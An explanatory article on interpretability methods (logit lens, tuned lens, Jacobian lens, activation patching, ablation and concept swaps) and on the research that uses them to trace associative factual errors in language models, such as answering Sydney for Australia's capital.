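# Tracing associative errors in language models through their intermediate representations

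## What an associative error is and how a model's layers are read

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Many of its wrong answers are closely related to the right one. When someone asks for the capital of Australia, a model may answer Sydney, the country's largest and best-known city, instead of Canberra. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) records an example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in, the model went through the cities of Australia and wrote "Then there's Sydney, which is the capital". Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, so the remark could be read as true, but the model was listing cities in the whole country.

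An associative error is a wrong answer that a model gives because the answer is related to the right one or to the words of the question, either in meaning or because the two often occur together. This cause is hard to establish because other causes can produce the same output. A model asked for the capital of Australia could also print "Sydney" because a user told it to, or because random sampling picked that word. Telling these cases apart usually requires looking inside the model, where researchers can often trace the error back through the layers to the point at which the wrong answer gained its lead. They look for candidates, which are possible answers, or intermediate concepts on the way to an answer, that are active inside the model whether or not it ever prints them. The wrong candidate that competes with the correct one is called the rival. In this example, Canberra is the correct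 candidate and Sydney is the rival.

### Ignorance, slips and falsehoods

Fluent but untrue output is usually called hallucination, a word that covers several different failures. One occurs when the model never learned the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the birthday of a computer scientist, Adam Tauman Kalai, as an example. A model that never learned the date can only produce a plausible one, and no particular wrong date is especially likely. The paper also reports that none of three popular models gave the correct title or year of his dissertation.

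*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates ignorance from association by behaviour. It calls an answer a "confabulation" if it stays wrong whatever one changes when asking, and a "semantic illusion" if it is wrong under one phrasing but right under another, or even right on another try with the same phrasing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the cause as a mismatch between the answer that the prompt logically supports and the answer that strong learned associations favour. Many of the errors in that study persisted even though the model answered correctly when asked about each relevant fact separately. Rewording the question is therefore an easy way to check for ignorance, but a correct answer proves only that the model stores the fact somewhere. It doesn't show whether the fact was active when the model answered "Sydney".

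Random slips occur because most systems choose each word at random from the likely continuations, weighted by probability, and so occasionally pick an improbable one. If the model instead always takes the highest-scoring word, these slips disappear but associative errors remain. The distinction blurs when the correct candidate and its rival have almost equal scores, because chance then decides between them. In a deliberate falsehood, the model has the right answer available but gives another because an instruction or its training calls for it, as when a user asks for a quiz with one planted mistake.

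Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by what happens inside the model. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That link can lead a model to say correctly that he studied in Chicago or incorrectly that he was born there. When a model gives a wrong birthplace, such as Portland, for an obscure name like Brenda Johnston, it draws little on anything it has stored about her. The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, 12,293 fill-in questions. For each wrong answer, they cut the pathway that carries information about the subject to the place where the answer forms, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated".

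The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of the errors depended heavily on the subject. The threshold is strict, since some correct answers fall below it too. It also measures only dependence on the subject's name, which does not show which competing answer the model chose or whether the correct answer was a likely candidate.

In the study, associated errors were mostly about well-known subjects. They made up 1% of responses for the least popular subjects and 14% for the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. Associated errors also look like correct recall inside the model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, existing detectors of false answers scored about 0.86 to 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. A general internal signal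 of falsehood is therefore a poor guide to associated errors, and it is more useful to find out which candidates were active and how strongly.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through the layers. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has 34 layers.

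The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Attention consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information between positions. In the question about Australia, heads can carry what the model has retrieved at the word "Australia" to the last token, where the answer forms. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It is made of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector of its own in proportion to its response. Much of the retrieval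 of stored facts happens in these MLP layers.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

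An associative error is best tracked by the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the rival's. It is negative when the rival is more probable. A difference of 2 makes the correct token e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the rival, while a difference of −1 makes the rival about 2.7 times as probable as the correct token. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final logit difference is also, apart from the rescaling, a sum of contributions from every head and MLP layer. Some contributions favour Canberra and others favour Sydney, and their sum determines which token has the higher logit.

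### The logit lens

Every middle layer holds a vector of the same length as the last one, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step early. This is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

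Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied the lens to questions similar to the one about Australia. They used 62 countries and US states. For 42, they paired the capital with a more populous city, such as Springfield with Chicago for Illinois. For the other 20, they paired it with a city that was not an obvious competitor, such as Marseille for France. They measured the difference in log-probability between the two cities, which equals the logit difference, at every layer of 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters.

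The results ranged from GPT-2, the smallest model, which favoured the big city at every layer, to Llama-3.1 405B, which favoured the capital throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured the big city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. When the wrong city was a harmless one, all three favoured the capital at every layer. Across the whole set, mid-sized models tended to show the largest reversals. So a model that answers correctly can still favour the wrong city in its middle layers, and an error of the Sydney type can mean that the later layers did not correct the preference for the wrong city. The curves show only which of the two tokens was ahead, not whether either was near the top of the model's list of candidate tokens.

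The logit lens also relies on the assumption that middle layers store information in the format the output step requires, which is roughly true near the end of a model but much less so earlier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the lens favours certain tokens regardless of content, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

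### The Jacobian lens and the reason for averaging

Two later methods insert a conversion step between the middle layer and the output. The tuned lens trains a conversion for each layer, a matrix plus a constant vector, so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Anthropic researchers (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), presents the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which derives the conversion from how a small change in the middle layer affects the final layer.

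A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of the middle vector, for very small changes. The researchers computed such tables for a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. They averaged over passages, over the position t where the change occurs, and over the positions t′ at or after it where the effect arrives:

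J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The reading is then softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h_ℓ unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The matrices only have to be fitted once, and each reading afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication.

Averaging matters because the slopes from one passage reflect both an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a certain word and its particular use in that passage. Suppose an activation stands for "spider". In a question about legs, a little more of it raises the score of "eight". In a passage about gardens, it might raise the score of "web". Over a thousand unrelated passages, these particular uses largely cancel, leaving the word that the activation tends to bring out in general, "spider". Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as ten passages were enough for the J-lens to overtake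 the other two lenses.

Counting effects on later words also helps. At the name "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball", although that word is unlikely to come next. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position score only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from including later words.

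### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens is a poor tool for tracing errors because it is trained to predict the model's final output, and so learns to exploit early hints of that output. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". On a scale where layer 100 is the top of the model, the tuned lens gave "red" at every layer from 38 onward. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah". Someone using the tuned lens to trace a wrong answer would see that answer early and miss the step that led to it.

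*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* offers an explanation. A conversion fitted by regression predicts what the final layer usually contains when a middle layer contains "basketball", and that prediction includes associations that later layers have not yet computed. A Jacobian shows which words would become more likely if the activation contained very slightly more "basketball". A change this small sets off no further computation, so the reading stays close to what the activation already contains.

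The mathematics is less clear-cut. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the J-lens as an approximation to a function f that takes a middle-layer vector to the average of the final vectors at that position and later ones. They then apply a theorem of Charles Stein. If the middle-layer vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution,

average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

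and the right-hand side is exactly the slope that least-squares regression finds. Under that condition the average Jacobian and the regression are the same matrix, and the review's contrast disappears.

The condition fails in real models. Discussing a related method of their own, Gurnee and colleagues note that activations are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than the one activation under study. A regression can attribute to an activation the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. The tuned lens also has a different target, since it is fitted only to the next token. The review's explanation is plausible, but it depends on how real activations behave and does not follow from the definitions. Yan and colleagues also measured the errors from curvature in f and from the non-Gaussian distribution in the open model Qwen3-8B. Both errors are smaller in layers closer to the last,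 which would explain the J-lens's poor readings in early layers.

### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the model's next word. The sets cover two-step questions, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme, and misspelled words. The score reflects how near the top of its list each lens ranked the intermediate concept at the lens's best layer. A lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

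| Lens | Conversion before the output step | Finding known intermediates | Predicting the model's next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Second | Second through most layers |
| Tuned lens | Trained to match the final prediction | Last | Best |
| J-lens | Average Jacobian | Best on all six sets | Worst through most layers |

The J-lens outperformed the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step questions and evoked concepts, and by a large margin on the other four sets. The tuned lens found almost nothing in the rhyme and evoked-concept sets, where the next token after the position being read was only a line break or a full stop. The ranking reverses in the last column, so a lens's accuracy at predicting the output is not evidence that it shows how the model reached that output.

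The inventors ran these tests themselves, on Anthropic's Claude models, and outside results are mixed. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the two lenses that are easier to run, using Gemma 3 4B and the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens listed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested the much older and smaller GPT-2 and found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Which lens is better evidently depends on the model, so it makes sense to run both.

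The J-lens has limits even where it works well. It gives noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers and shows only the next word in the last few. Each direction in the lens belongs to one token, so a concept that takes several tokens appears as a fragment. On a transcript about blackmail, for example, the top entries were "black" and "ext". This matters for names of places and people, which often span several tokens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* predicts false positives as well as omissions.

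### Patching, ablation and swapping

A reading shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The same is true of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations, such as whether a passage is in Spanish. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed by reading information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To learn whether a candidate affected the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

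Activation patching does this with two runs. In the clean run the model answers correctly. In the corrupted run, on an altered prompt, it answers wrongly or loses the relevant information. The researcher copies one internal activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, say the residual stream at the last token in layer 20, and lets the remaining layers proceed. A common measure of success is the share of the lost logit difference that comes back:

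recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose that one wording of the question gives a logit difference of 2 in favour of Canberra and another gives −1, so that Sydney wins. After the patch the difference is 0.5. Recovery is (0.5 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.5, and the model now answers Canberra because the difference is positive. In this example the answer changes only when recovery exceeds one third. That threshold depends on the raw differences, so it helps to report them beside the ratio. Barez and colleagues caution that the ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly equal differences, because the denominator approaches zero. They also note that it can fall below 0, when a patch moves the difference further from the clean run's value than the corrupted run's was, or rise above 1, when a patch moves it past the clean run's value.

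Ablation removes something and shows what depended on it. The target may be a whole head or MLP layer, whose output the researcher replaces with zero or with its average value. It may also be a single direction in the residual stream. If w is the direction for a concept, the ablated vector is

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves everything perpendicular to w as it was. A large change in the answer is evidence that the model relied on the removed part. No change is weaker evidence, since another pathway may carry the same information.

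A swap exchanges two concepts in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. The J-lens supplies a direction for every token (the rows of W_U J_ℓ), and Gurnee and colleagues use two of them, one for the concept present and one for its replacement. They compute how much of each direction the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and write the result back. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Because the two directions are rarely perpendicular, they compute the amounts with a pseudoinverse, which separates the overlap. A swap tests a more specific prediction than an ablation does, because the answer should change to the one that fits the new concept. Exchanging "spider" for "ant", for example, changed a count of eight legs to six. Directions from the J-lens also had more effect than those from the other lenses. On two-step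 questions, ablating them disturbed the output about twice as much. The J-lens directions are still approximate, and an ablation may remove only part of a concept.

### What a diagnosis has to show

To explain the answer "Sydney" as an associative error, one has to show that the rival candidate was active inside the model and caused the answer, and determine whether the correct candidate was available.

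A lens or a probe can show that the rival answer is active. "Sydney" should rank high in the middle layers, before the stage at which every lens shows the word the model is about to output. A high rank doesn't show that Sydney caused the error, since the model may activate many facts about Australia that play no part in the answer. Testing for cause requires an intervention. If removing or weakening the Sydney direction moves the logit difference towards Canberra, and removing a random direction of the same size does not, Sydney was contributing to the error.

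The availability of the correct candidate is the easiest of these to overlook. "Canberra" may appear in the readings a little below "Sydney", or it may take over once "Sydney" is suppressed. Either result shows that the model had the answer and that something outweighed it. Its absence from a reading is weaker evidence, because the lens may have missed it or split it into fragments. Suppressing "Sydney" can be enough to bring out "Canberra" if it was present, but otherwise only makes room for the next association, which may be "Melbourne".

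## One-step facts: why related wrong answers are active at all

A one-step fact connects a subject to an attribute through a single relation. In the question about Australia, "Australia" is the subject, "has the capital" is the relation and "Canberra" is the attribute. Questions that chain several facts also involve intermediate concepts, so one-step facts are the simplest setting for studying where a wrong answer like "Sydney" comes from. Models retrieve far more about a subject than the question requires and then narrow it down, so related wrong answers are active even when the model answers correctly.

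### From a name to its attributes

A language model processes text from left to right, so in the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the vector at "Jordan" can draw only on the name. It contains nothing that indicates whether the prompt will concern his sport, his country or his team. The early MLP layers add many stored facts about him to this vector at once, among them basketball, the NBA and Chicago. Researchers call this step enrichment. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) relies on earlier research for this step and examines what happens next.

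In the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", the answer has to form at the last token, "of". Attention heads in later layers copy attributes from the name to that position. Chughtai and colleagues found that some heads copy the same attribute whichever one is requested, contrary to an earlier proposal that heads copy only the requested one. On this prompt, one such head adds a substantial amount of "basketball", which the researchers describe as misfiring. The same kind of head adds no sport for Stephen Hawking, because his name doesn't activate one.

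All the prompts in the study put the subject before the relation. When the relation comes first, as in "The capital of Australia is", the model has already processed "capital" by the time it reaches "Australia", so it could in principle retrieve more selectively. The study doesn't show whether models do this.

### The additive account

Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering 10 relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They kept only prompts whose correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. The correct answer usually ranked first.

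Their main tool was direct logit attribution, which applies the output step to the contribution of a single component instead of the whole residual stream. It gives the amount that one attention head or MLP layer adds directly to the logit of "basketball", for example. The researchers went a step further for attention heads. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens,

output of head = sum over tokens k of (attention to k) × (what the head copies from k)

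so they could split its effect on "basketball" into a part that comes from "Michael Jordan" and a part that comes from "plays the sport of".

This split separated the heads into subject, relation and mixed heads. In subject heads, the subject tokens contribute on average more than ten times as much to the correct answer's logit as the relation tokens do. One subject head raises the score of "basketball" but of no other sport, while another raises the scores of several facts about a country, including its currency and its cities. Relation heads have the opposite ratio and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, whatever the subject. On prompts about capitals, they raise the scores of many capital cities by nearly the same amounts for every country. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLP layers at the last token behave much like relation heads, raising the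 scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

The correct answer, "basketball", scores highest because both the name and the word "sport" raise its logit, whereas "Chicago" gains mostly from the name and "tennis" mostly from the relation. Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components each raise the correct answer's logit independently, their outputs differ clearly from one another, and their combined output favours the correct answer even if it is not the top output of any one component. Their example is a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 if a number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed penalty subtracts 1.5. The number 4 gets −0.5 and the number 6 gets 0.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

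The scores that remain on wrong answers are visible in the model's output. The table shows where some of these answers rank among all tokens, with 1 as the highest.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Rivals of the right type | Rivals related to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France (1) | Belgium (2), China (14) | Paris (3), Europe (13) |
| The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy (1) | Albania (2), Egypt (14) | Rome (3), ancient (34) |
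| Tom Brady plays the sport of | football (1) | golf (3), baseball (4) | quarterback (5), NFL (24) |
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | Manchester (1) | Cambridge (2), Edinburgh (3) | computer science (14), Bletchley Park (30) |
| England has the capital city of | London (1) | Kuala Lumpur (36), Beijing (41) | Queen Elizabeth (220), English (237) |

"Rome" is the third most likely token after a prompt that asks for a country, although it can't be a correct answer. Its high rank makes sense only because it is associated with "Colosseum". "Albania", the second most likely token, has no obvious link to the Colosseum and probably ranks high because of the word "country". Cambridge, where Turing studied, is both a university and closely linked to him, so both the category and the subject can make it more likely. Wrong answers that fit both are the most likely to outrank the correct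 one. The ranks don't show how close they came, because the second most likely token can be almost as probable as the first or much less probable.

The researchers suggest that training leaves so many wrong candidates active partly because the softmax function magnifies differences between logits. A moderate score on a wrong answer therefore increases the loss only slightly, as long as the correct answer's total is clearly higher. A sum of several simple circuits may also be easier to learn than one circuit that finds the exact answer.

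The study kept only prompts that the model handled well, so it explains why rivals are active but does not analyze any errors. Direct logit attribution also leaves out indirect effects, where one component changes the output of a later one. The researchers describe the boundary between types of head as somewhat arbitrary and do not quantify how much each mechanism matters. They also found signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, which would make selection in those models more precise than it would be under the simple sum.

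### The calculation for Canberra and Sydney

An additive system can give a wrong answer without losing any stored fact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the subject "Australia" adds 2.0 to the logit of Canberra and 3.0 to that of Sydney, which appears with Australia more often. The relation "capital" adds 1.5 to Canberra and 0.3 to Sydney. Canberra gets the 1.5 for being a capital, whichever country it belongs to, so London would get a similar amount from "capital" but almost nothing from "Australia".

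| Contribution (invented numbers) | Canberra | Sydney | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject "Australia" | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Relation "capital", full strength | 1.5 | 0.3 | +1.2 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | **3.3** | **+0.2** |
| Relation "capital", 60% strength | 0.9 | 0.18 | +0.72 |
| **Total with the weaker relation** | **2.9** | **3.18** | **−0.28** |

With the relation's contribution at full strength, Canberra scores 3.5 and Sydney 3.3, which makes Canberra about 1.2 times as probable. If that contribution falls to 60%, Canberra's score drops by 0.6 to 2.9, while Sydney's drops by only 0.12 to 3.18. Sydney is then about 1.3 times as probable as Canberra. Reduced attention to "capital" is one possible cause. By the formula for a head's output, a head that gives "capital" 60% as much attention also copies 60% as much from it, if nothing else changes.

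If s is the strength of the subject's contribution and k that of the relation's, both 1 at full strength, then

logit difference = 1.2k − 1.0s

and Sydney wins whenever k/s is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A relation signal 17% weaker is enough, and so is a subject signal just over 20% stronger. In both cases the subject still gives Canberra at least its original 2.0, so a test of what the model stores about Australia would find nothing missing.

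The formula also predicts that weakening the subject can correct the error. With the relation at 60%, halving the contribution of "Australia" gives Canberra 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 and Sydney 1.5 + 0.18 = 1.68. Canberra again has the higher total, even though the model now draws less on what it has stored about the country. Real models have hundreds of contributions, and later layers respond to what earlier ones have added, so actual errors may not follow these numbers.

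### Tracing facts through neurons

Chughtai and colleagues examined each MLP layer only as a whole and left individual neurons for later work. Many researchers regarded neurons as too confusing to interpret, because one neuron often responds to unrelated texts and a single fact seemed to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) revisited these objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it, and used the J-lens to translate the added vector into words.

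One neuron in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are on unrelated subjects, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a 2026 paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, similarly reports that most neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all their effect.

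Neurons with readable outputs let researchers follow a fact through the model. Shone and Dunlap found that recall runs through several interpretable paths. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), removing a fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. As the researchers removed more of the relevant neurons, the probability of the correct answer's first token fell gradually. We would expect this if the neurons' contributions add up, and it extends the additive picture from a handful of heads to dozens of small contributions.

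In one test the researchers altered the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author. Presumably the remaining contributions, for concepts like "Latin American" and "writer", supported both men, and the altered neurons had supported García Márquez in particular. According to 凤凰网, the study suggests that some hallucinations arise this way, with a plausible answer replacing a missing one.

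This matters for diagnosis because damage to the correct candidate produced "Borges", an error that looks like the result of a strong rival. The researchers induced this error, so it shows that a missing fact can lead to a closely related answer, but it can't be used to estimate how many natural errors have that cause.

### Neighbouring concepts in the J-lens

Some rivals are attributes of the subject, and others appear because activating one concept often activates more of the same kind. The J-lens makes some of these visible. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count silently the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the early readings were "lines", "sentence" and "length". "Forty" followed in the middle layers, together with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".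 In another experiment, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and "lemon" appeared near the top in some of them.

In a larger test, which bears more directly on how a model chooses between related answers, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it in one word. They used 14 categories and compared 10 candidate answers in each. Just before the answer, the candidates' ranking in the J-lens closely matched their ranking by output score, and the match improved towards the later layers. The J-lens and the output therefore tended to have the same runners-up.

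To test whether the readings reflected a cause of the model's answers, the researchers swapped the directions of two candidates throughout the prompt. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby. They repeated this with many new items from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the new item reached the top five in 88% of trials. The balance between these directions therefore strongly influences which of several related candidates a model produces. However, no candidate is wrong in this task, so the result concerns the choice among related candidates, not factual errors.

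A list of neighbours can also make more candidates look active than really are. Words with similar meanings may have similar directions in the lens, so an activation that contains only one of them will also score highly on the others. Suppose the directions for "forty" and "fifty" both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. An activation with 5 units of "forty" and nothing else scores 5 on "forty" and 5 × 0.8 = 4 on "fifty". Similarly, "Sydney" could appear just below "Canberra" in a reading without being a separate candidate.

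A partial remedy from the inventors of the J-lens is to search for a small set of directions, typically no more than 25, whose weighted sum best approximates the activation, instead of scoring every direction separately. This usually gives a less repetitive list. If "Sydney" remains in the list alongside "Canberra", the case for two distinct candidates is stronger.

The researchers found that concepts compete to some extent for a place in this limited set. They leave open whether one concept takes over abruptly, as neuroscientists believe happens when something enters human awareness. If it does, an error could be traced to the layer where the wrong concept overtook the right one, whereas gradual competition would spread the cause over many layers, as the additive account implies.

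### Two places where recall can fail

Enrichment and selection can each go wrong. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for both kinds of failure in the open models Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used about 80,000 fill-in prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", and counted an answer as wrong if the model's most likely capitalised token was not the start of the correct answer.

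For each wrong answer, they checked whether the model had retrieved the correct one. They applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP layer at the subject's last token and noted the correct answer's best rank. If it entered the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), they concluded that enrichment had worked but the model had failed to select the answer, and they called the case an extraction hallucination. If the correct answer never ranked that high, they called the case an enrichment hallucination.

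| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

In Llama-2 and Pythia, the correct answer was detectable in most errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has larger gaps in its general knowledge than newer models, but overall accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia answered even fewer questions correctly and still had mostly extraction failures. The logit lens may also work better on some models' MLP outputs than on others'. When it misses a correct answer that is present, the method misclassifies the error as an enrichment failure.

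These shares are not comparable with the 16% of errors that Cheang and colleagues classed as associated, because they classified errors by dependence on the subject, while this test measures whether the correct answer was available. An extraction failure in which the rival answer is closely tied to the subject would meet both criteria and is the clearest case of an associative error.

To test the causes, Yu and colleagues compared two runs of each question. The first was the ordinary run with the wrong answer. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name and kept the noise samples that moved the model towards the correct answer. They then transferred single activations between the runs and measured the change in

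log [p(wrong answer) / p(correct answer)]

which is the logit difference with its sign reversed. For enrichment failures, the largest effects came from MLP layers in the lower part of the model at the subject's name. For extraction failures, they came from attention in the upper layers just before the answer. The locations match the two stages of recall, which makes it less likely that the division is an artefact of the 1% threshold.

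Noise in a name can improve an answer, as the Canberra calculation predicts, because weakening the subject weakens the rival answer most. The frequencies also fit this account. For extraction failures, 55% of the noise samples made the model prefer the correct answer to the wrong one, compared with 14% for enrichment failures. The lower figure makes sense if the name brings up little to begin with, because the wrong answer must then come mainly from the rest of the prompt, and disturbing the name should change little. The 55% needs some caution, because noise strong enough to erase the subject would leave the model choosing between the two answers on other grounds, and the correct one would sometimes win by chance.

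Yu and colleagues also measured the association between words by the inner product of their input vectors, averaged over the three models. In extraction failures, the subject's association with the wrong answer was 1.69, against 1.17 with the correct one. In enrichment failures, the values were 0.81 and 0.47. The wrong answer had the stronger association in both groups, but subjects in the extraction group had stronger associations with both answers. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that associated errors mostly concern well-known subjects. The groups differ less clearly in confidence. The paper's text describes the models as less certain in enrichment failures, but its table gives a lower entropy for them (4.54 against 4.76), which means greater certainty.

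The researchers then used the two locations to design a repair. They trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly, with two additions to ordinary fine-tuning. One raised the correct answer's probability in the outputs of selected MLP layers, and the other raised it relative to the wrong answer in the outputs of selected attention layers. They tested the models on rewordings of the same questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama-2 answered 47.6% of the reworded questions correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of its previously correct answers, compared with 82.3%. Pythia and GPT-J gained about 9 percentage points on reworded questions.

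So knowing where recall fails helped, but more than half of the reworded questions still produced errors, even though training had included the correct answers. The method also needs those answers in advance, so it cannot correct a mistake that nobody has noticed.

### Facts that models store but do not recall

Later work on much stronger models also attributes more errors to failed recall than to missing knowledge. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, describes a study by Google Research and the Technion that assessed models fact by fact instead of scoring isolated questions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Models that reasoned before answering recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly. By these figures, recall failures were several times as common as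 missing facts. They don't identify the component at fault, since a stored fact can fail to reach the output for several reasons.

One such reason lies outside the two sites that Yu and colleagues identified. Anthropic's companion study to the work on neurons, which 凤凰网 also describes, examined 23 models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to delete dangerous knowledge. Some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written-out answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

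With four of the unlearning methods, the correct answer seemed to form midway through the model and lose its lead near the output. Training had strengthened a group of neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. When the researchers removed a single direction from the activations of models trained with two other methods, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. Unlearning suppresses answers by design, so these are not natural associative errors, but they show that a correct candidate can persist through most of the model's layers and still lose to late contributions unrelated to the question.

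## Two-step questions: the wrong unspoken intermediate

To answer some questions, a model has to work out something that appears in neither the question nor the answer. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the model has to identify the animal as a spider and recall how many legs a spider has before it outputs a word. The spider is an unspoken intermediate. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, with one hop for each fact. Each hop works like the recall of a single fact, in which the model retrieves many related candidates and then narrows them down, so it can select a wrong candidate at either hop. If it does so at the first, the final answer can be wrong even though the model makes no further mistake.

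### An error made on purpose

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues produced such an error deliberately. They used the J-lens to confirm that "spider" was active in the middle layers of a Claude model, then swapped it for "ant" at every token position. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

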